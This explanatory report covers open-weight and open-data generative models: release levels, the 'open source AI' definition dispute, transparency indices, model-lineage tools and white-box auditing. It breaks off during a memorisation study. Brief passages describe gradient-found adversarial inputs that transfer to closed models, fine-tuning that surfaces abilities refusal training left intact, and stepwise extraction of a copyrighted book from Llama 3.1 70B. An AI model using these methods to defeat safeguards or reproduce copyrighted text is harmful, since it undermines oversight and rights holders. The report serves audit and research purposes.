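# Open-weight and open-training-data generative models: what openness changes for transparency, auditing, fine-tuning and safety

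## What do "open weights" and "open training data" mean?

A generative model is a computer system that produces text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. Chatbots and image generators run on such models. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it over the internet, or it can publish the model along with some of what went into making it. People call published models "open", but what developers release varies widely. A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine its outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Open training data means that the developer has published the material the model learned from, in full or nearly so, or has identified it precisely enough for others to reconstruct most of it. Open weights are common, but open training data is much rarer,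 and people can use it to answer different questions.

### From data to weights

To train a language model, developers first collect text. They copy large parts of the public web, add books, computer code and other sources, and then filter out spam and other unwanted material and remove duplicates. For an image model, they gather and filter pictures paired with captions in much the same way. The choice of filters and the share given to each source both affect the result, so two developers who start from the same web pages can end up with different models.

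Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model starts with a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, called its architecture, and millions or billions of weights set to random values. The training program feeds in a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, pretraining adjusts the weights *w* to minimize the sum of −log *p*<sub>*w*</sub>(next token | preceding text) over the whole corpus. After enough training, the model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

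Later training stages keep changing the same weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of openness and security from ETH Zurich, list midtraining on specialised material such as code and mathematics, then fine-tuning on example instructions with good answers, then a stage that rewards the model for answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide from the European Open Source AI Index, explains that pretraining builds general representations from huge web scrapes, while fine-tuning shapes the model into a role, such as a helpful assistant. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The published file contains a single set of numbers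 that combines the effects of every stage.

### What each part lets an outsider do

A person who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, paying only for hardware and electricity, and can fine-tune it without sharing their data. These are the main benefits Katie Steen-James describes in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), published by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot withdraw an open one once people have downloaded it.

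Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has white-box access, which means they can read and change its weights and internal computations. Someone using a closed chatbot has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. The developer of a closed model can still grant deeper access privately, for example to a government auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

People can search a published training set. A newspaper can look for its own articles, and a private person can look for their home address. A researcher can look for questions from a benchmark, a standard test of ability, because training on those questions may account for a model's score.

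The training pipeline is the code, settings and records that turn training data into weights. It shows what the developer filtered out and how the training ran. There is no agreement on how much of the pipeline a developer must publish for it to count as open. Zingg and colleagues set the minimum as the code for data processing, training and evaluation, with documentation. Some developers also publish training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Anyone with the pipeline, the data and a lot of computing power can train a similar model from scratch, but its weights will almost certainly differ from the original's.

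Some experiments are possible only when a model's training data, training code and checkpoints are open as well as its final weights. The Open Source Initiative describes one such study of OLMo, a language model from the research institute Ai2, in which researchers put new information into the training data and then used the checkpoints to follow how the model memorised and forgot it.

Someone who has a model's weights may still need its training data, because the data cannot be recovered in full from the weights. Each weight is the sum of its random starting value and all the small changes made during training, and that sum does not show what the individual changes were. The weights also take up far too little space to hold all the data. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, while two trillion tokens of English, at roughly four characters a token,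 take up about 8,000 gigabytes, more than 500 times as much. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, calls the process "highly lossy compression" into a table of numbers.

Models memorise some passages of their training text, and researchers have extracted fragments of it just by prompting, even from closed models. A long passage reproduced word for word is good evidence that it was in the training data, but failure to reproduce a passage proves very little. No known method recovers the full list of sources from the weights.

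### The levels of release

A developer can publish or withhold the weights, the data and the pipeline separately. Zingg and colleagues sorted language models by these three components as of October 2026, and the examples below are theirs.

| Release level | Examples | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 family | Send inputs and read outputs |
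| Closed weights, with open data, open pipeline or both | No notable examples | Search the data or read the code, with only black-box access to the model |
| Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3 | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model |
| Weights and data | Zyphra's Zamba2, SEA-LION v1 (Singapore) | Also search the training data |
| Weights and pipeline | ALIA (Spain) | Run, inspect and fine-tune the model, and read how the developer trained it, without seeing the data |
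| Fully open | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland), Hugging Face's SmolLM3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | All of the above, and train a similar model given enough computing power |

The row for open training data with closed weights is empty, though nothing technical prevents a company from publishing its data while keeping its weights private. The likely obstacles are that the data would help competitors and would let copyright holders check whether their work is in it before deciding to sue. Zingg and colleagues report that this kind of legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of training data that developers publish. Because the row is empty, nearly everything known about the value of open data comes from models whose weights are also open.

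The levels of openness are less distinct than they look in a table. NVIDIA withholds the part of Nemotron 3's data that it has no right to redistribute, and a small fraction of SmolLM3's data is not public either. Zingg and colleagues still count both as fully open, because they accept a release that contains a large portion of the data. That seems a reasonable working rule, but the missing data may be what someone wants to search.

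A model can also be less open because of the models it was built on. The first version of SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore, came with open data. For version 3, the developers further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2, whose data is closed, so it is a weights-only model whatever they disclose about their own work. For this reason, Blankvoort wants developers to disclose every dataset used to train a model and its predecessors, and warns that they often claim full openness while obscuring parts of that history.

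Synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, raises a related problem. NVIDIA's fine-tuning data for mathematics and coding consists largely of answers from language models. Anyone can read those answers, but the models that wrote them may be closed. A model trained on another model's outputs can also inherit traits that no reader of the dataset would notice.

### Which data, and in what form

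"Open data" on a model's download page may refer to much less than a reader expects. Blankvoort observes that developers often publish the fine-tuning data but keep the pretraining data proprietary, and the European index therefore scores the two separately. A fine-tuning set may hold thousands or millions of example exchanges, while a pretraining corpus may run to trillions of words and is the source of most of the model's knowledge about people, places and languages. Someone investigating why a model declines certain requests would start with the fine-tuning data, but finding out whether the model was trained on a particular novel requires the pretraining corpus.

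Developers also disclose training data in varying detail. Blankvoort distinguishes four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, which mostly helps people assess rights; the exact mixture, which helps theoretical evaluation; the filtering method, which helps replication; and the full dataset, which other open-source developers need. Under the index, any one of these counts as satisfactory disclosure, so a model can score as open on data even if the text itself is unavailable. Zingg and colleagues are stricter. They require that outsiders be able to largely reconstruct the data pool, and they reject descriptions that depend on an unreleased filtered subset.

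Many developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the pages they trained on, because they have no right to redistribute the pages or cannot afford to store and serve them. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list as open data if it is precise enough, but call it a weaker form of release. Pages can disappear, and the books portion of RedPajama, a public pretraining dataset, is no longer available. Licence terms can also change, as they did for a collection of Finnish news text. Whoever controls an address can replace its content, either by accident or to plant material in the data of people who later train on the list.

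An auditor who downloads the listed items two years after training therefore examines a different collection from the one used to train the model. If the developer published a checksum for each item, which is a short code computed from the file's contents, the auditor could tell which items had changed but could not recover the originals.

### The dispute over "open source AI"

In ordinary software, "open source" has a settled meaning. Everyone gets the source code, which is the text that programmers write and a machine translates into a running program, and a licence to use, study, modify and share it. Companies also call models "open source" when they publish the weights but not the training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that this overstates how transparent such models are, since nobody can reproduce a model without the training code and data.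 They prefer "open-weight", as do many policy writers.

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the matter in October 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition carries over the four freedoms from software and specifies what a developer must supply so that people can exercise them. The developer must release the parameters, including the weights, and the complete code used to train and run the system. For the data, however, the developer must supply "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This must fully describe all the training data, even data the developer cannot share, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list all publicly available data and all data obtainable from third parties, and explain how to get them, for a fee if necessary.

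Weights alone fail this test. The Open Source Initiative's commentary, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, describes more complicated requirements for training data, which depend on what the law permits. Developers must share data that anyone may copy and pass on, and say where to find data that is merely public or for sale. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, thoroughly enough that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records.

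The Initiative's main reason is that the law often lets developers train on data but not share it. Privacy rules protect medical records, separate arrangements protect much Indigenous knowledge, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. The Initiative argues that requiring all data to be public would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. It also argues that source code matters because it is the form in which a programmer would change the program. The volunteers who helped draft the definition concluded that people who want to change a model rely more on the training and data-processing code than on the original data.

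Critics reply that this defeats the purpose of the term. Kühn, writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends free-software licences, complains that the definition does not require that the public be able to reproduce the scientific process that built the system. He says the Initiative refused a stronger rule because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. His ideal is public, freely licensed training data, but he says he does not yet know whether anything less could respect users' rights, and he thinks an answer may take a decade.

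The Free Software Foundation, which originated the four freedoms, is stricter. FOSS Force (2025) reports that the foundation will call a machine-learning application free only if all the training data and related scripts are free. It accepts that using a nonfree system may be ethically excusable in medicine, but still considers the system nonfree. In slides for FOSDEM, a yearly meeting of open-source developers, the foundation added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. A similar proposal was made in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) process, through which the volunteers behind the Debian operating system decide policy. It would have kept models without their original training data out of the main Debian archive, but the proposer withdrew it.

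The Initiative has the stronger argument about changing a model, because most people who adapt one fine-tune its existing weights, and few could afford to start again from the raw corpus. Its critics have the stronger argument about studying a model. Nobody can search a description of the data for their own name, however detailed it is, and the OLMo experiment, the Initiative's own favourite example, depended on having the full dataset. The fear that no models would qualify has also faded. Pythia and OLMo passed the Initiative's trial of the definition in 2024, and Zingg and colleagues now list thirteen models or model families as fully open, although at least three of them lack some of their data. They also consider the Initiative's treatment of data too loose.

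Version 1.0 of the definition is still current after two years, and people still disagree about it. In September 2025 the critics Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens told FOSS Force that they remained unconvinced, and some in the movement doubt that "open source" can apply to AI at all. In the autumn of 2026 the Open Source Initiative began a series of invited discussions, the first planned for Raleigh and Barcelona, to gather views on the definition's future.

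## Does an open release tell outsiders how a system was built?

Downloading an open-weight model doesn't tell you where its training text came from, how much computing power the training used, or whether another model wrote some of the data. Outsiders can learn this only if the developer documents it or releases the data and code. Since 2023, researchers have scored developers on how much they disclose. Open-weight developers score higher than closed ones on average, but some of the most popular open-weight models come with very little information about how they were built.

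### How much developers disclose

Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the best-known measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and paid labour, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the company discloses the five largest public datasets behind its model, and another is whether it discloses which existing models that model derives from.

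The team asked companies to report on their flagship models, and seven of the 13 did. For the other six, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, the team collected public information and used an AI agent to look for anything it had missed. A company earns points for disclosing information, and the score doesn't measure whether that information is true.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition. That drop exaggerates how much companies changed. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without those four, the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74%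 in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, although Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 and left the researchers to write it in 2025.

Five of the 13 companies had flagship models with open weights. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and AI21 Labs scored 66. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, the three open developers whose models people use most, averaged 30, slightly below the average of roughly 35 for the eight closed developers. Stanford CRFM reports that open developers outscored closed ones in every part of the Index, but with only five open developers, that result depends heavily on IBM and AI21 Labs. Both sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, which finished in the top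 three with a closed model. Business customers may demand more documentation, which could explain these companies' high scores.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest, but it describes models that their developers have since replaced. These include Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists among the scored models.

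The European Open Source AI Index ranks the same developers quite differently. It rates individual systems on 14 points, such as whether people can get the base model's data, the fine-tuned weights and the training code. As of August 2026 it listed about 120 systems. YuLan-Mini, from China's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, came first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. IBM's Granite was below the middle of the list, and AI21's Jamba was next to Llama 4 in the bottom third. Developers score well on the European index mostly by releasing things people can download and study, whereas they score well on the Stanford-led index by answering questions, nearly all of which a company can answer without publishing its dataset.

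A third set of scores shows smaller differences between open-weight and fully open models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the documentation rules in the EU's AI Act. The mean was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38, but the smaller Apertus 8B scored 32, only one point more than eight models that included versions of Gemma and Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. So a developer that releases only weights can do fairly well on a legal checklist. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, which its developer made by fine-tuning another company's model, scored lowest, with 18.

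### What later releases leave out

A company's score may not describe each of its models equally well. In *What Carries Forward?*, an audit from October 2026, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied the 24 pretraining indicators from the Stanford-led index to 41 language-model releases from 17 families. The 27 weights-only releases met an average of 5.19 indicators, and none met more than 10. The other 14, which they call open source or reproducible, also gave outsiders substantial access to training code and to data or information about it. These met an average of 16.07 indicators, and none met fewer than 14.

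The gap between the groups is partly a result of the method, because Islam and Zaman sorted releases by some of the same things they then scored. Two indicators cover whether outsiders could replicate the data and whether they can get the training code. All 14 reproducible releases met both and no weights-only release met either, which accounts for 2 of the 10.88 points between the averages. Three more indicators, on how the developer processed the data, account for another 1.9 points. A developer who publishes the processing code will usually meet those too. Islam and Zaman caution that the gap does not measure an independent effect of openness.

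None of the reproducible releases reported the mix of languages in the training data in the way the indicator requires, and only three reported the mix of subjects. Of all 41 releases, only two fully reported the computing power used in the final training run, and none fully reported how much the training data overlapped with the model's evaluation tests. An outsider with OLMo's data can count the languages, but that takes much more work than reading a table.

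Some of these results depend on the wording of the indicators. No release earned the point for giving a third party direct access to its data, even though several of the developers let anyone download their data.

Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the one before it in the same family. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 for its early models to 5, then 4, then 3 for V4-Flash. Meta named Llama 1's data sources and gave the share of training that each received, but for later versions it gave only broader descriptions or categories.

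A release can also lose information while its total stays the same or rises, as happened in these two comparisons from Islam and Zaman:

| Releases | Score out of 24 | Indicators gained | Indicators lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 to OLMo 3 | 17 to 17 | Web crawling, mix of subjects, computing hardware | Computing power used in the final run, who provided it, models that OLMo derives from |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 6 to 8 | Methods, purposes and techniques of data processing, computing hardware | Use of the company's user data in training, mix of languages |

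Outsiders therefore have less information about which other models contributed to OLMo 3 than they have for OLMo 2, although both scored 17.

A developer could lose a point without withdrawing any document. Islam and Zaman credited earlier documentation only when the developer stated that it still applied, so a team that kept the same procedure without saying so lost the point. ChatGPT did the first round of coding. Both authors then checked every entry, but the second reviewed existing records instead of scoring independently, so we don't know how often two independent scorers would agree. A one-point change in a single family may therefore mean little. The evidence that documentation has not steadily improved is stronger because it comes from ten families.

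Downloads have also shifted towards models with undisclosed data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Part of the decline reflects a change in the kinds of models people download. Many of the early popular ones were small models such as BERT, which classify text or convert it into numbers for searching, and their training data was easier to publish than the much larger collections used to train chatbots. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) surveyed 16 notable open releases of recent generative models and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source AI Definition.

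### What a full release contains

Apertus shows how much a developer can publish. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, lead the project with CSCS, a supercomputing centre. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the October 2026 technical report for version 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues say that full openness covers weights, data, code, recipes and values.

The release has two main models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It also includes checkpoints from each major stage of training: continued pretraining, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. The smaller model has another checkpoint from after training on preferences between pairs of answers. If the final model refuses a harmless request, a researcher can put the same request to each checkpoint and find the stage at which the refusals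 began, instead of having to guess from the final weights alone.

The project publishes a list of every training dataset, with its version and licence. Outsiders can download them all, many from their original publishers, so the record depends on those publishers keeping their files available. The project hosts the data it assembled, including the fine-tuning examples, the preference pairs and four collections of its own, some of which contain material from NASA and the Smithsonian.

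The code is in 14 repositories and covers data preparation, training and evaluation. The recipes are the settings and decisions that would not be clear from the code alone, such as how much of each dataset to use and in what order. Xu and colleagues also describe experiments with alternative methods, review the pretraining run, and print the chatbot's system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before each conversation.

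The project's charter sets out the principles that should guide the models' behaviour. Anyone can read it and check whether the models' answers follow it. The developers used the charter in training, but only the smaller model went through the stage designed to align it with the charter. The charter therefore explains more about the smaller model's behaviour than the larger one's.

Even Apertus has gaps. Its first version met 15 of the 24 indicators in Islam and Zaman's audit. People must accept a usage policy before downloading the final models. Version 1.5 is a continuation of version 1.0, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so anyone investigating what version 1.5 learned needs the records of both. The preference data includes answers from other models. Where those models are not fully open, Zingg and colleagues would call them opaque components of an otherwise transparent release.

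Xu and colleagues write that readers can trace every claim in their report to something in the release. Most developers offer far less, but it is still harder to prove that a file produced the weights than to find the file.

### Which model derives from which

Many people use copies of models that someone other than the original developer has changed. Some uploaders fine-tune models, and others quantise them, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Longpre and colleagues studied downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek at 9.6%.

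The documentation for Apertus or OLMo is useless to someone who does not know that their copy derives from one of those models. Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the parent in a field called "base_model". *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that this field is optional and nobody verifies it, and cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, but a blank field does not distinguish them from undocumented copies.

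The longer descriptions on the site are patchy too. Of the about two million models studied in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% had a model card, a page where the uploader can describe the model's training and uses. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words.

Uploaders also seldom name the training data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with 1.92 million models and kept those with at least one "like", plus their recorded ancestors, for a total of 152,246. They could identify a training dataset for only 39,942 of these, about a quarter, even counting datasets that an ancestor had declared. The share is probably lower among all 1.92 million, because most models have no likes and hobbyists' experiments tend to have worse records.

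Some of the missing information exists but is hard to find. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) had to combine several kinds of metadata to build a family tree from 2.56 million records. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used a published set of model cards that lacked their structured fields, including any "base_model" entry. A simple program that picked out model names in the remaining text found the correct parent in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. All of these cases had a known parent, so the method would probably do worse on the rest of the site. Still, Hugging Face could fill in many blank fields from the text of its own pages.

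A model's weights can provide evidence of its parent when the uploader leaves the parent out or lies about it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a map of all public models in which researchers would use weights to infer missing links. This works because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting values end up with unrelated weights. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a quantised copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

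The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge, which is a model made by averaging the weights of several others. If *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the sampled weights of the possible parents, and *y* is the sample from the merged model, the tool finds the shares *α*<sub>*i*</sub> that add up to 1 and bring Σ *α*<sub>*i*</sub>*x*<sub>*i*</sub> as close as possible to *y*. In one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

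In a test on 15 real models with well-documented parents, the tool correctly identified the parent of all 13 models whose parent was in the comparison set, and it produced no false matches. The test was small, and people can defeat such tools by altering a model's weights to disguise its origin.

Disputes over whether one model was derived from another have been hard to settle without an accepted test. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen. Bin Adil and Aamir say people argued about the number for days before anyone pointed out that unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. That comparison makes the accusation more plausible, but no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

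Comparing weights does not help detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, because the new model does not copy any of the other model's weights. If the answers came from a closed model, outsiders may have to rely on the developer to say which model produced them.

### One application, part by part

Most people use a model through an application, which adds more parts. Suppose a company uses Apertus 1.5 8B to build a chatbot that advises tenants. It pays for a closed model to write 20,000 questions and answers about housing law and fine-tunes Apertus on them. It then trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to match the style of a city's housing office. When a tenant asks a question, a retrieval program searches a collection of laws and guides and adds relevant passages to the model's input. The company also writes a system prompt and installs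 filters that block some questions and answers.

| Part | What an outsider can inspect |
|---|---|
| Base model (Apertus 1.5 8B) | Weights, training data, code, recipes and copies from earlier stages |
| Synthetic questions and answers | The text, if the company publishes it, but not the closed model that wrote it |
| Fine-tuned weights | Everything that changed from Apertus, if the company publishes the weights, though not which examples caused the changes |
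| LoRA adapter | The added weights, if the company publishes them separately |
| System prompt | The exact instructions, if the company publishes them |
| Retrieval | The search program and documents, if the company publishes them, though the collection may change later |
| Filters | The rules or filtering model, if the company publishes them, and otherwise only which requests fail |

If the company publishes nothing, only the first row is open. Outsiders can use that row only if the company discloses that it started from Apertus, and such information easily gets lost. Jewitt and colleagues looked at models whose repositories included a full licence and a copyright notice, which says who owns the work. Only 5.75% of the applications using those models kept the notice.

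The company that runs the model on its computers may change it too. *Silent Updates* (2026) assessed seven such hosting companies and found that the main gaps in disclosure concerned quantisation and changes to the underlying model. A user may therefore know the model's name but not exactly which version they are using.

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that a landlord can always keep the deposit. Its answer depends on the tenant's question, the retrieved passages, the system prompt, Apertus's original weights, the changes to those weights from fine-tuning and the adapter, and the output filter. An outsider who puts the question to the original Apertus might get a correct answer. That would suggest that the company introduced the error, but the cause could be a false synthetic answer, an outdated guide in the collection or a badly worded instruction.

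If the company publishes everything except the document collection, outsiders can run the chatbot with passages they choose and may find that it repeats whatever a guide says about deposits. They still can't tell whether the system retrieved an outdated guide for the tenant's question.

A closed part makes it especially hard to show that something was absent from a system's training. The Apertus developers left out web pages whose owners had asked crawlers to stay away. The company cannot promise the same for its chatbot, because the closed model that wrote the 20,000 answers may have learned from those pages. It is easier to show that something was present. If a guide is in the data used to train Apertus, it was also part of the chatbot's training, whatever else the company keeps secret.

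Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, is an example of an application with closed parts. Proton launched it in July 2025 and called it open source. When the European Open Source AI Index assessed it that August, Proton had not disclosed which models it used, and the only clue was a trace in the web app's code pointing to Mistral 7B. Dingemanse (2025), writing for the index, called it the least open "open" assistant the index had listed. Proton replied that Lumo was not itself a model and that its privacy policy named the four models it used: Mistral's Nemo and Small 3, OpenHands 32B (a fine-tuned version of Qwen), and OLMo 2 32B.

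That answered part of the criticism. OLMo 2 is fully open, but the other three models are not, and Proton had not published the system prompt or the routing program that decides which model handles each question. A user who got a strange answer could not tell whether OLMo's training data was relevant. Dingemanse concluded that Lumo could at best be "as open as the least open system they use", and in practice less open because of the undisclosed routing.

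This rule is sensible for judging Proton's claim that the whole assistant is open source, but it is too strict as a guide to what people can learn. A researcher can study OLMo thoroughly, and the findings will apply whenever Lumo uses it unmodified. The index still ranked Lumo last in August 2026. Proton has since added Apertus 1.5, which it runs on its own servers, and users can choose to send anonymised feedback to the university teams that developed it. Users who know that Apertus wrote an answer can look into the data the model was trained on, but they would need the system prompt to know what instructions the model was given.

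## What can an auditor learn from the weights alone?

Outsiders may know little about how a developer built an open-weight model, but they can still test it. An AI audit is a structured check of whether a model meets some standard, such as treating job applicants fairly or refusing to help plan a cyberattack. The auditor may be a government agency, a university team or a journalist. Most auditors of a closed model have only black-box access, through the chatbot or an API, a connection that lets other software send the model requests. An auditor with the weights can keep a copy of the model, calculate how likely it is to produce a given answer, look at its internal computations and train it further.

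### What the weights add to question-and-answer tests

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for deeper access, when outside audits of the leading closed models relied mainly on black-box tests. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

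Someone with the weights can search for failures more systematically. They can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to work towards an input that makes the model misbehave. The resulting text is often gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Some attacks that researchers developed this way on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are closed.

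Auditors can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and giving an answer. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. Another is steering, in which the auditor changes the activations and observes how the answers change. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show, because developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

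An auditor can do most of this without holding the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor's programs run on the developer's servers and can do everything except copy the model.

| What the auditor wants to do | Least access that allows it |
|---|---|
| Ask test questions and try attacks by hand | A chatbot or an ordinary API |
| Calculate the probability of a chosen passage | An API that returns the probability of each token in text the auditor supplies |
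| Calculate gradients, use probes, steer the model or fine-tune it freely | The weights, or programs that can use them on the developer's servers |
| Keep the same model, repeat the audit later and let others repeat it | A copy of the weights |

An auditor can be sure that a model hasn't changed only by having a copy of it. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a closed model have to trust that updates won't change its behaviour. An auditor who finds a fault through an API may be unable to reproduce it a month later, and may not know whether the developer fixed the fault or just blocked the test question. With a downloaded model, another team can compare checksums to confirm that it has the same file, and then run the same test. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise researchers to start with small, open models, largely because others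 need to replicate their findings.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that such access carries fewer risks than deeper access and shows how a system would behave in practice. The last advantage matters for open models too, because a company may alter the model or add parts around it, and a test of the downloaded weights may then not describe the chatbot people use. An auditor who wants to know what a chatbot tells its users should therefore test the chatbot directly. The weights are more useful for finding out what people could make the model do.

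### Calculating whether a model has memorised a passage

The value of exact probabilities is easiest to see in tests for memorisation. The probability *P* that a language model will continue a given opening with a particular passage of *n* tokens is the product

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>,

where each *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of the correct token, given the opening and all the earlier tokens in the passage.

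Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to reproduce a particular 50-token passage, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole passage is *P* = 0.9<sup>50</sup>, which is about 0.005, or one in 194. An auditor who can only sample answers has a 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*k*</sup> chance of seeing the passage at least once in *k* tries. That auditor needs about 135 tries for an even chance of seeing it, and about 19,000 to estimate *P* with a standard error of a tenth of its value. An auditor with the weights can calculate *P* by running the text through the model once and multiplying the probabilities of the correct tokens. For a 100-token passage with the same probability per token, an even chance of seeing it takes about 26,000 tries, while the calculation still takes one run.

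*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used as training data. The team chose half of the 200 at random and the rest by hand, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

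For each book, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which took about 27,000 calculations for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extractable if the probability was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 tries on average.

A model might produce 50 tokens of a book by chance, so they also ran the test where memorisation should have been impossible. They tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on in-copyright books, and tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Only copyright notices and widely quoted passages crossed the threshold. In one of the new novels, every other passage had a probability below 10<sup>−15</sup>. The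 threshold therefore looks cautious, and the results probably underestimate memorisation.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, at least by this test. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was a striking exception for some popular titles, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and the first Harry Potter book. At the 0.1% threshold, extractable passages covered about 96.3% of the Harry Potter book. Much of it remained extractable at far higher thresholds, as this comparison with two other models trained on Books3 shows:

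| Minimum probability | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.89% of the book | 25.48% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 75.44% | 15.00% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 43.26% | 4.40% | 0.08% |

An average would not have shown this, because only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, had coverage below 0.4% at all three of these thresholds in all three models.

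Cooper and colleagues then tried to get the whole Harry Potter book out of Llama 3.1 70B. They gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and kept several of the most probable continuations at each step. As the text grew, they fed the model only its recent output, adding a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

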